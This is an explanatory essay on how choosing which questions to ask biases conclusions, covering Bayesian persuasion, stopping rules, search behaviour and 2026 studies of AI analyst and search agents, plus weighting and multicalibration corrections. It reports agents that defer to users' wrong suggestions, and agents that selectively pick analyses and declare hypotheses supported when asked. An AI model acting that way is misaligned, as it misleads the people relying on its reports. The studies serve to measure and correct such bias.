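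You could spread your credence over several possible rules and update on all of them together, though no computable reasoner can do this for every rule a speaker might follow. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes methods for when the rule is unknown. But a reader who is confident of the wrong rule gets no protection. Someone who believes that the strength-only agent picks its questions at random will move from 65 percent towards 90. They were sure beforehand that they wouldn't be misled on average, but only because they averaged over the wrong possibilities.

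The chooser may also have good reason to expect a reader's opinion to move. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, when two people start with different credences, each expects more information to bring the other closer to their own starting credence. If your credence in a claim is 50 percent and mine is 80 percent, I expect a conclusive test to leave you at 80 percent on average, while you expect it to leave you at 50 percent on average. We can both update perfectly and still disagree about whether the test will tend to raise your credence.

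Other readers know the rule but ignore it. For example, a newspaper may report that "90 percent of answers favour the bridge" and mention further down that all the questions were about strength. Salow accepts that people generally give too little weight to how their evidence was selected, so Parfit's reading plan might well change a person's beliefs, even though it couldn't bias the evidence in Salow's sense.

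### Influencing a reader who makes no mistakes

A reader who knows the rule and updates perfectly may still make the decision the chooser wants more often than they otherwise would. The choice of questions can't change the reader's expected credence, but it can change how often that credence passes some threshold, which is often what a decision depends on.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and must report the results in full. A prosecutor who only wants convictions does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge, who knows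 all this, gives each of those 60 a 50 percent chance of being guilty and convicts them. The judge's average credence in guilt is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, but the judge convicts twice as many people as after a conclusive investigation.

The prosecutor needs to design a test with just the right error rate. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, an early version of *Influence through ignorance* (2007), show that control over when to stop is enough to influence a decision. In one example, the chair of a hiring committee wants to hire a candidate regardless of quality. The chair can ask for another reference letter or call a vote, and everyone sees every letter. Because the chair knows no more than the other members, calling a vote reveals no hidden information.

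Say the committee's credence that the candidate is good starts at p, and the chair will call a vote if it reaches either an upper limit h or a lower limit l. Let q be the chance that it reaches h first. The evidence arrives in small enough pieces that the credence doesn't jump past either limit. Since the expected credence at the end must equal p, we have q × h + (1 − q) × l = p, and so

q = (p − l) / (h − l).

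If the chair never gives up on a candidate until the case is practically hopeless, l is close to zero and q is close to p/h. For a candidate who starts at 50 percent, this gives:

| Credence the committee needs to hire | Chance of being hired | Chance if the candidate is in fact bad |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 56% | 11% |
| 99% | 50.5% | 1% |

If the committee always collected evidence until it knew the truth, it would hire only the 50 percent of candidates who are good. When the committee requires only two-thirds confidence, the chair raises the hiring rate to 75 percent. The committee is still perfectly calibrated, because two-thirds of the people it hires are good, as it believed when it voted. The chair's power comes from stopping while the committee is still unsure, so that power almost disappears if the committee requires 99 percent confidence.

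An agent can steer its own inquiry toward a conclusion it favors by choosing when to stop. If it wants to act on a claim, starts at 50 percent credence, and stops investigating as soon as its credence reaches two-thirds, it will act on half of the false claims it investigates. This inquiry is unbiased by Salow's definition, and Salow mentions a similar case in which someone stops as soon as they have strong enough evidence that they are popular. Nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs at any stage, but it could have avoided many of its mistakes by continuing to investigate.

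Brocas and Carrillo also consider a committee that can find out the truth for itself at a cost. The chair then has to continue until the members no longer think investigating is worth the cost. In their model, if the original threshold is two-thirds and the cost is 30 percent of the value of a safe alternative, the chair must continue until the credence reaches 80 percent. This cuts the chance that a bad candidate is hired from 50 percent to 25 percent, even though the members never investigate.

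A rival source of evidence can limit this influence too. USC's *Too Much Information?* (2008), a press release about the published paper, reports that competition between sources leads them to release more information and can sometimes remove the effect entirely. In the laboratory experiment in *Information gatekeepers*, two opponents could each pay for public evidence to influence a decision-maker. In theory, when evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side should collect less and the other more. Participants behaved much as the theory predicted, with mistakes in about 15 percent of cases. They were more prone to collect evidence for too long than to stop too soon.

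## What happens when people and AI systems choose what to look into?

People and AI systems tend to let their current opinion or someone else's suggestion guide what they look into, and this can change what they conclude. The size of the effect varies widely. In recent experiments, a suggested answer had no effect on some AI systems, but it moved one from finding no support for a hypothesis in nine runs out of ten to finding support in nine out of ten.

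### Guessing a hidden rule

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, and an experimenter told them whether each one fitted. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and will hear "yes" both times because those triples fit both rules. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show them that their guess was wrong.

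Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, call a test *compatible* if the proposed triple fits the tester's current guess and *incompatible* if it doesn't. In Wason's study, the six people whose first announced rule was correct had made an average of 1.79 incompatible tests for every compatible one, compared with 0.24 for those whose first announced rule was wrong. Twenty-one of all 29 participants eventually found the rule.

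Psychologists often cite this as a demonstration of *confirmation bias*, the habit of seeking evidence that supports what one already believes. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that compatible tests can be perfectly sensible. It depends on how the guess relates to the truth:

| Current guess | Hidden rule | Can a compatible test refute the guess? | Can an incompatible test? |
|---|---|---|---|
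| Even numbers going up by two | Increasing | No | Yes (1, 2, 3 fits the rule) |
| Increasing | Even numbers going up by two | Yes (1, 2, 3 doesn't fit the rule) | No |
| All even | Increasing | Yes (6, 4, 2 doesn't fit the rule) | Yes (1, 2, 3 fits the rule) |

Wason's ratio therefore detects a poor question policy only when guesses tend to be too narrow, as they were with his very broad rule. To work in every row, a measure would have to use something like information gain, the amount a tester can expect to learn from each test.

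Jhaveri and colleagues played a version of the game with language models. Each of 80 games began with a triple that fitted four plausible rules, including the hidden one. The model then had 45 turns, and on each turn it stated its guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. Eight models played, but the paper counts eleven because three of them played both with and without writing out their reasoning first.

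The models found the rule in 6 to 73 percent of games, depending on the model. All of them favoured compatible tests, which fit their current guess. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so between about one in eight and two in five tests were incompatible. Models with higher ratios generally did better, both among those that reasoned first and among those that didn't. But reasoning improved results without raising the ratio. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 percent while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

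Two prompts that psychologists had designed for people also helped. The first has the model pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple that is opposite in that respect. The second has it look for two complementary rules at once, labelled DAX and MED, and replaces "yes" and "no" with those labels. In the six cases where the model reasoned before answering, the success rate rose from 42 to 56 percent, averaged over the two prompts. The other five cases averaged 19 percent without either prompt, 25 percent with the first and 13 percent with the second.

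The prompts may not have worked by producing more incompatible tests. With the first prompt, the model QwQ-32B improved from 50 to 59 percent, while its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. Jhaveri and colleagues defend Wason's measure by arguing that their hidden rules are also generally broad. But one of their sample rules is "all prime numbers", which only about one in 500 triples satisfies within the range they used. When a rule is that narrow, a compatible test is often the right choice.

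The new habit carried over to other tasks. Jhaveri and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the tests it had proposed under the first prompt. They gave it problems from a mathematics competition and allowed up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. It eventually solved 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for the same model without this training. A larger model gained less, and that gain could have been due to chance.

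All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Searching for documents

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies (14 preregistered) with 9,906 participants. When people searched the web, their prior beliefs influenced the search terms they chose. Because search engines return results that match the terms narrowly, the results gave people little reason to change their minds. For instance, someone who suspects that a food is unhealthy might search for its dangers and find pages about them. The same thing happened with AI chatbots. According to Tulane University, where Leung works, ChatGPT's answers often mentioned opposing views briefly, but users still became more convinced of the view their query favoured.

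These people knew what they had typed, so on Salow's account of biased inquiry they should have allowed for the fact that a search for dangers will turn up dangers whether or not the food is safe on the whole. Apparently many of them didn't allow for it enough. Leung and Urminsky found that prompting users to correct for their narrow searches did little, and Scientific American reports that pointing out the bias in users' search terms changed their final opinions only slightly. Changing the algorithm to return broader results whatever the user typed worked better, and participants rated these results as just as useful and relevant as the usual ones.

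Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten newer models as search agents. They invented small fictional worlds so no model could know the answers in advance. In one experiment, each question had a right answer and a wrong one, with three short documents supporting each. For example, records from the time might name the true author of a book, while later records named somebody else. The agent could take eight actions, each either searching by keyword or opening a document. In half the trials, the user just asked the question. In the other half, the user also named the wrong answer as the one they believed, said they weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

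They mainly measure how much accuracy an agent loses because of that suggestion. An agent can lose accuracy by looking in the wrong places or by misjudging what it finds. The last two columns below help separate these causes by giving the share of trials in which a document supporting the right answer appeared in the agent's search results, and the share in which the agent opened one.

| Model | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Opposing document appeared: without → with suggestion | Agent opened it: without → with suggestion |
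|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% |
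| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% |

(Claude Fable 5, the tenth model, returned too many empty answers for a fair comparison.)

Newer models differ from one another at least as much as the older ones do. The suggestion had no detectable effect on three of the Claude models. It changed what the two GPT-5.6 models searched for, while Qwen3-Next mostly saw the opposing documents in its results but didn't open them. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened an opposing document, but still gave the wrong answer in 45 percent of the trials where it did. Its question policy was largely fine, and better questions wouldn't have fixed its answers.

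Even GPT-5.6 may have had no preference for confirming the suggested name. With the suggestion, 79 percent of Luna's queries contained the name, up from 14 percent, but Luna may have just copied it into the search box, and a keyword search for a name returns pages about that name. Telling the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis restored 40 of the 42 points that Sol had lost. The same instruction improved GLM-5 by 30 points, although GLM-5 opened hardly any more opposing documents than before. MiniMax did 10.5 points worse with the instruction.

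These losses may not reflect attachment to a hypothesis, since an agent that defers to its user might behave the same way. In another condition, which is closer to an agent choosing its own questions, the agents stated their own hypothesis before searching. Changes in their accuracy ranged from −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only the largest gain, GLM-5's, was detectable, so this condition gives less cause for concern.

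An agent that resists a user's suggestion can still be swayed by the order in which results appear. In a second experiment, Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the first page of results. Opus 5 chose the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often when the document supporting it came first than when the document supporting the right answer did. It could take only three actions per trial, and in 142 of 200 trials it never opened a document supporting the right answer. It chose the wrong answer in about 40 percent of those trials and in none of the other 58.

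A third experiment gave the agents a record of ten earlier steps, which either followed a dead end or were equally long but neutral. Qwen3-Next found the productive line of search in 87 percent of trials after the neutral record, but in only 23.5 percent after the dead end. The success rates of seven other models dropped by 4 to 17 percentage points, and one model's didn't drop at all. Describing the earlier work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference, so the agents don't seem to have been defending their own past choices.

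### A hundred analyses of one dataset

A researcher with a fixed dataset still has many questions to choose from. Suppose you want to know whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. You could measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad (the *stock*) or by recent arrivals (the *flow*). You also have to decide which survey questions measure support, which countries to include, and which other differences between countries to adjust for. Each combination of choices gives you a slightly different question to answer with the same data.

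In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) let AI agents make these choices and recorded everything they tried. The agents worked on four topics: immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each topic, prompts described 20 agents as scientists with strong views on one side and another 20 as scientists with strong views on the other. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same data. They were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result.

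Each agent designed and ran ten statistical analyses in each of ten rounds, and could see all its earlier results as it did so. After the tenth round, it chose one of the hundred analyses as its final report.

The agents reached opposing conclusions. On immigration, they estimated how support for welfare changes with a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Agents with pro-immigration views tended to report positive effects and those with anti-immigration views negative ones, and the averages were 2.0 percentage points apart. That gap was 72 percent as large as the 2.8-point gap between pro- and anti-immigration human research teams that had analysed the same survey in an earlier study. The agents' conclusions also differed by belief on the other three topics, and a rerun on immigration with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, gave a similar gap.

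The human figure is less certain than the 72 percent suggests. It comes from data on 158 researchers in 71 teams, which Borjas and Breznau (2026) used in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* to argue that researchers' politics influenced their results. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced their numbers but traced the association between politics and results to a coding error, which had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. With the error corrected, the effect of ideology is no longer statistically significant. This doesn't affect the gap among the AI agents, but it may affect the comparison with people.

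In the first round, agents with opposed beliefs got nearly identical results on all four topics. Their averages then drifted apart from round to round, and moved further apart when each agent picked its final report. Both the drift and the final choice contributed substantially to the gap.

Of these two steps, only the exploration was an admissible selection in Dawid's sense, which matters for calibration. By design, an agent chose each round's analyses before seeing their results, but it chose its final report after seeing all hundred. Bias is unsurprising when an agent picks a favourite from known results. The drift during exploration is more interesting, because an admissible policy produced it.

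Among the agents' recorded analyses, those that used the stock of immigrants leaned strongly towards negative results, and those that used the flow leaned towards positive ones. The pro-immigration agents used flows more often and stocks less often than their opponents did. More generally, the more an analytical choice favoured positive results, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it (a rank correlation of 0.72). This covariance between the choice of question and its answer biases a count of answers.

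The agents could also justify each step. Two of them saw nearly the same negative estimate from a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and planned to adjust for them. That concern is reasonable, and the adjustment didn't favor the agent's position, since analyses that included it were negative more often than analyses that pooled all the countries.

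Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, so that any remaining link between immigration and attitudes to welfare was accidental. Agents with opposed beliefs still reported opposed effects, 0.8 points apart, which was less than half the gap on the real data. So a gap can appear even when the data contain no real link.

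A second AI system, running on GPT-5.4, judged whether each final report contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports, at similar rates for the two sides. The gaps above include only reports that passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also rated 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The human reviewers didn't agree very closely, and their average pass rate was 69 percent. None of the reviewers, human or AI, saw the other 99 analyses behind a report, so they could judge whether the reported analysis was sound but not how it had been chosen.

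Miao and colleagues couldn't measure the agents' calibration because the agents never gave probabilities for how an analysis would turn out. An agent might have had accurate expectations about every analysis and picked the ones likely to suit it, or it might have had distorted expectations and picked analyses it honestly thought were best. Either would produce the same widening gap. The other experiments here can't show which happened, because none measured calibration alongside the choice of questions. Xiao and Yu's agents did state a confidence with each answer, but they don't report whether those confidences were calibrated.

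### How unusual is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the *m-value*, for detecting selective reporting. The familiar p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how often random variation in the data would produce a result this extreme if there were no effect. The m-value holds the data fixed and asks how often other acceptable analyses would produce a result this extreme. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, then

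m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t).

The factor of two accounts for results that are extreme in either direction. If someone reports the result of an analysis drawn at random in this way, the m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about 5 percent of such reports would have an m-value below 0.05. A share much larger than that would suggest that people aren't reporting typical analyses.

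Estimating m requires a large collection of acceptable analyses. Miao and colleagues took every analysis their agents had run on the immigration question, added those of 20 agents with no assigned belief, and kept the 4,392 that passed the AI review. The collection cost about $100 to produce. Of these analyses, 71 percent gave a negative estimate. The middle 95 percent had Z-scores (the estimate divided by its standard error) from −5.3 to 2.9. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its Z-score is above about 2 or below about −2, so this dataset can yield significant results of either sign without any obvious mistake.

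They then compared 897 analyses from 42 human teams with this collection. One anti-immigration team reported a Z-score of −12.2, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence, but the result's m-value was 0.03. Of all the human analyses, 13.5 percent had m-values below 0.05 and 1.8 percent below 0.01. Of the statistically significant human analyses, 40 percent had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7 percent of the agents' significant analyses.

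Miao and colleagues take this excess as a sign of substantial selective reporting, but it could have other causes. An m-value depends on who produced the collection of analyses, and about 20 percent of the human analyses used types of method that the agents never tried. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran newer versions of the same kinds of agent on the immigration data and compared them with 20 of the human teams. On three of seven measures of welfare support, the estimates from Anthropic's agent were bunched more tightly than the human ones. If agents' results are bunched in this way, ordinary human results will often land in the agents' tails even if nobody selected them. Rebuilding the collection with GPT-5.4 gave very similar m-values, which suggests that the choice of agent matters little, but both collections could differ from human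 practice in the same direction.

A small m-value also doesn't mean that an analysis is wrong. If most analysts overlook an important adjustment, the few who make it will get unusual results.

### Is a stated belief enough?

Two other studies from 2026 cast doubt on how easily a belief alone can steer an AI analyst.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, with GPT-5.5. Each agent ran the immigration analysis 20 times under each of three prompts. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies changed some of their methods but barely moved their average estimates, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 for both. Another prompt explicitly told them to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Under that prompt, Claude Code declared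 the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex did so in 5, up from 3.

Claude Code mostly did this without lowering any stated standard. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans specified in advance what would count as support, such as four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the instruction to find support, only eight did. At least ten of the other twelve runs concluded in favour of the hypothesis, compared with two of the nine neutral-prompt runs that had set no rule. The bias entered when the agent drew its conclusion, after it had asked and answered its questions.

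In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses across three datasets, four language models and five prompts. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible in the prompt had only a modest effect, while asking for supporting results had a much larger one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt that openly encouraged fishing for significance than with the most sceptical prompt.

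| Study | Language models | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of asking for supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 as a check | Large gap between opposed beliefs | Not tested |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7; GPT-5.5 | No detectable change in estimates or verdicts | Support rose from 10% to 90% of runs for one agent, and from 15% to 25% for the other |
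| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; two Qwen3 models | Modest | Large |

Several differences in design might explain the conflicting results. Miao and colleagues began every round with the words "Recall your perspective on this research question", so their agents received ten reminders of the assigned belief. The prompt also told the agents to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible. This is stronger than mentioning a belief once, though it doesn't tell the agents to find support for it. The agents also had to run a hundred analyses and pick one. Alizadeh and colleagues let their agents decide how many analyses to run and averaged the estimates from all of them, which would hide a biased final pick. They also compared an anti-immigration belief with no belief at all, which would probably produce a smaller difference than comparing two opposed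 beliefs. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matter.

The AI auditor used by Bertran and colleagues read the full transcript of each run, while the reviewers in the study by Miao and colleagues saw only a summary of the final analysis. The auditor rejected 53 and 57 percent of the runs under the two prompts that asked for supporting results, compared with 21 to 23 percent under the other prompts. These rejections narrowed the differences between prompts but did not remove them. A reviewer who can see which questions an analyst asked, and in what order, seems to catch a good deal of selective searching that would not be visible in a final report.

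In all three studies the belief came from a prompt, so the results mainly show how well agents play an assigned role. They don't reveal which questions an agent would favour if it had its own aims.

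## Can conclusions be protected whatever questions are chosen?

An agent can heavily favour some questions and reach an unbiased conclusion about the whole list, provided the list is fixed and the agent draws from it at random, gives every question some chance of being drawn, and records those chances. If it doesn't draw at random, the conclusion depends on an assumption about what guided its choices. Testing by betting needs neither a list nor random draws, but it controls only how often the agent rejects a true hypothesis.

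### Weighting each answer by its chance

In the bridge example, 90 of the 100 strength questions and 40 of the 100 corrosion questions have favourable answers, so the true share is 65 percent. Suppose an agent is much more interested in strength and asks 90 strength questions and 10 corrosion questions, drawn at random within each type. It typically gets 81 favourable answers on strength and 4 on corrosion, a raw share of 85 percent.

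To correct this, divide each favourable answer by the chance that the agent would ask that question. The chance was 0.9 for strength and 0.1 for corrosion, so each corrosion answer stands for ten questions:

81/0.9 + 4/0.1 = 90 + 40 = 130 out of 200 = 65%.

This is *inverse-probability weighting*. Survey statisticians call the general formula the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, write for a list of N questions as

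estimate = (1/N) × (s₁y₁/π₁ + … + s_N y_N/π_N).

Here yᵢ is 1 if the true answer to question i is favourable and 0 if it isn't, πᵢ is the chance that the agent asks the question, and sᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Since sᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, the expected value of sᵢ/πᵢ is 1. Each question therefore contributes yᵢ on average, so the estimate is unbiased whatever the agent's reasons for setting the chances. Even if the agent asked about strength nine times as often because it hoped the design would succeed, its expected estimate would still be 65 percent.

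The argument fails if any πᵢ is zero. An agent that asks all 100 strength questions and no corrosion questions estimates the favourable share as 90 out of 200, or 45 percent, because the formula in effect counts every corrosion question as unfavourable. No other weights would help, because the 90 favourable answers are compatible with any true share from 45 percent (no favourable corrosion answers) to 95 percent (all of them favourable).

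Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated draws, which is roughly its typical error.

| Strength asked | Corrosion asked | Weight of each corrosion answer | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 0 | Undefined | No unbiased estimate |

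In the third row, a single corrosion answer stands for all 100. If it is favourable, the estimate is about 95 percent, and if not, about 45 percent. The estimates average 65 percent over many repetitions, but no single agent would report a number near that.

The error also depends on how the agent draws its questions. In many recent methods, a separate weighted coin toss decides whether each question is asked, so the total number asked varies randomly. In the second row, that would raise the typical error from 7.4 to 9.6 points. Skalnes and Oberst prove that for large lists, fixing the total in advance is never worse than separate coin tosses, whatever each question's chance of being asked. Here it would bring the error down to about 8 points.

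An agent may also change the chances as answers come in, as long as it sets each chance before seeing the corresponding answer. Plain averages of such data are biased, as in the adaptive clinical trials described earlier. Weighting helps, but Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, warn that weighted averages can be heavy-tailed, meaning they are occasionally very far off. They address this by limiting how much each observation can add to the estimate's variance.

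### Using credences as a first guess

Plain weighting makes no use of what the agent believes about the questions it skipped. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start from a prediction for every question and use the answers to correct the predictions. Their predictions come from a machine-learning model, but the method makes no assumption about where they come from, so an agent's credences would do. If fᵢ is the credence in a favourable answer to question i, the estimate is the average over the whole list of

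fᵢ + sᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ.

The expected value of each term is fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) = yᵢ, so the credences cancel out and the estimate is unbiased even if the credences are very inaccurate. The two agents from the earlier example agree about strength but assign corrosion questions credences of 0.4 and 0.9. Each asks 90 strength questions and 10 corrosion questions, and gets 81 favourable answers on strength and 4 on corrosion.

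| | Accurate agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted favourable answers, out of 200 | 90 + 40 = 130 | 90 + 90 = 180 |
| Correction from strength answers | (81 − 81)/0.9 = 0 | (81 − 81)/0.9 = 0 |
| Correction from corrosion answers | (4 − 4)/0.1 = 0 | (4 − 9)/0.1 = −50 |
| Estimate | 130 (65%) | 130 (65%) |

Ten randomly drawn corrosion questions were enough to expose an error that no number of strength questions could have revealed.

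Good credences still help, because they make the estimate less noisy. The part of the variance that depends on the question policy is proportional to the average of (yᵢ − fᵢ)² × (1/πᵢ − 1), so a bad prediction adds the most variance on a question the agent was unlikely to ask. If each agent decides independently whether to ask each question, with probability 0.9 for some questions and 0.1 for others, the accurate agent's estimate has a typical error of 7.4 points and the overconfident agent's has 10.5. Plain weighting, which uses no credences, gives 9.6.

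The same formula determines which question policy gives the most precise estimate. Zrnic and Candès show that the chance of asking each question should be proportional to the expected size of the prediction error. For a calibrated credence p, that size is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.30 for strength and 0.49 for corrosion. An agent with time for 100 questions should therefore ask roughly 38 on strength and 62 on corrosion. The overconfident agent believes it is equally sure about both subjects, so it would ask 50 on each. Its estimate would be less precise but still unbiased.

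An agent that is wrongly certain could give a question almost no chance of being chosen, which would make the estimate extremely noisy. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the agent's preferred probabilities with equal probabilities for all questions. In their sequential experiments, they give the two equal weight.

They tested the method on data where the true answer was known. One test estimated how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election, using a Pew Research Center survey. A model predicted each person's answer from background facts such as age and party, and the method favoured people whose answers were hard for the model to predict. It needed over 85 percent fewer answers than a simple random sample to reach the same precision. Most of that reduction came from using predictions. Compared with a random sample that used the same predictions,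 choosing whom to ask reduced the number of answers needed by about 25 percent. In an analysis of age and income in census data, it reduced the number by over 60 percent.

Choosing questions with a poor model can work worse than drawing them at random. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten people, the active method did worse than random sampling with the same model. When they retrained the model after every hundred answers, the active method needed about 30 percent fewer answers than random sampling. Skalnes and Oberst also find that sampling with equal probabilities can do better than sampling with unequal ones if the predictions used to set the unequal probabilities are very bad.

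Zrnic and Candès's sequential method takes questions in a fixed order and decides only whether to ask each one. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, let the evaluator pick any question from the list at any time, which is closer to a question policy in the sense used here. The evaluator estimates what share of a large set of test questions a new language model would answer correctly, without asking it all of them. It uses records of older models to judge which questions are informative, and updates its predictions after every answer. It draws each question at random, with probabilities based only on earlier answers, and the estimate is unbiased even if its predictions about the new model are wrong. In their experiments, the method matched the precision of uniform sampling with up to five times fewer questions.

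The estimate is unbiased for any number of questions, but the margin of error relies on a large-sample approximation. With 1,200 questions, a simple bound that holds for any sample size put the model's accuracy within 1.57 of the estimate, which is useless because accuracy can only lie between 0 and 1.

### When the agent didn't draw at random

Most inquirers don't choose their questions by tossing coins, so nobody knows each question's chance of being chosen. A reader can try to work out from the questions' features how the agent's selection differs from the full list. *Multicalibration* is a way to prepare for many possible differences at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to guard against discrimination, so that a predictor that is right on average couldn't be systematically wrong about some group of people.

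Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use a version based on weightings. Let x stand for the recorded features of a question, such as its type, Y for its answer (1 or 0), and p(x) for the predicted chance of a favourable answer. Choose a class C of weightings, each of which assigns a number c(x) to every question. The predictor is multicalibrated, up to a tolerance α, if

|average of c(x) × (Y − p(x)) over the asked questions| ≤ α for every c in C.

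The errors have to average out under every weighting in the class, much as a logical inductor's errors do in the long run under every generable weighting.

Which errors are caught depends on which weightings the class contains. Suppose it contains only the weighting that counts every question equally. After asking 90 strength and 10 corrosion questions, a predictor could say 85 percent for every question and pass, since 85 of the 100 answers were favourable. But on the full list it would be 20 points too high. If the class also contains a weighting that counts only corrosion questions, the predictor fails, because its average error on those is 45 points. The algorithm that Kim and colleagues use searches for such a weighting, adjusts the predictions to reduce the error, and repeats until it finds no more violations. Here it would end up near 90 percent for strength and 40 percent for corrosion.

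The corrected predictions give the right average for the full list, and for any other mix of the two types. To see why, let w(x) be the ratio between how common questions with features x are in the target population and how common they are among the asked questions. Corrosion questions make up half of the full list but a tenth of those asked, so their ratio is 5. For strength questions it is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Weighting the asked questions by w turns any average over them into an average over the target:

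average of Y over the target = average of w(x) × Y over the asked questions

average of p(x) over the target = average of w(x) × p(x) over the asked questions

Subtracting one line from the other gives

error on the target = average of w(x) × (p(x) − Y) over the asked questions.

If w belongs to the class C, multicalibration guarantees that the right-hand side is at most α in absolute value. Kim and colleagues call this *universal adaptability*. The builder of the predictor doesn't have to know the target in advance, as long as C contains the right ratio for whatever target comes up later. If a client asks about a list that is 80 percent corrosion questions, the same predictor gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50 percent, without any new answers.

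If the class does not contain w but contains some c close to it, the error is at most α plus the average gap between c and w, because p(x) and Y never differ by more than 1. That gap can be large. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, predictors estimated voter turnout for populations that differed more and more from the people interviewed. A predictor whose class consisted of decision trees did well when a decision tree also described the difference between the populations, and badly when a smooth formula did. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the theory by showing that a multicalibrated predictor also stays multicalibrated to some extent on the new population.

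Another of their tests used two American health surveys that sampled different kinds of people. Within 15 years, 27.7 percent of the adults in the first survey had died, compared with 17.6 percent in the second (after weighting). Using the first survey's death rate to estimate the second's would therefore give an error of 10.1 points. Reweighting the first survey to resemble the second cut the error to 2.4 points. An ordinary predictor trained on the first survey was off by 1.1 points, and a multicalibrated one by 0.5. The multicalibrated predictor wasn't best for every group. Among people aged 75 and over, for example, it was off by 2.2 points and the ordinary one by 0.5.

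Multicalibration can't make up for missing answers. If the agent asked no corrosion questions, their ratio is infinite and no weighting can represent it. If the agent asked only ten, the corrected credence of 0.4 could easily have been 0.3 or 0.5.

The first line of the derivation also assumes what statisticians call *ignorability*, which means that among questions with the same recorded features, those the agent asked are as likely to have favourable answers as those it didn't. Suppose the agent chose its ten corrosion questions after seeing an unrecorded laboratory summary, and eight answers were favourable. Weighting would then wrongly give 81/0.9 + 8/0.1 = 170 out of 200, or 85 percent. Multicalibration would produce the same error, and the recorded answers would not reveal it.

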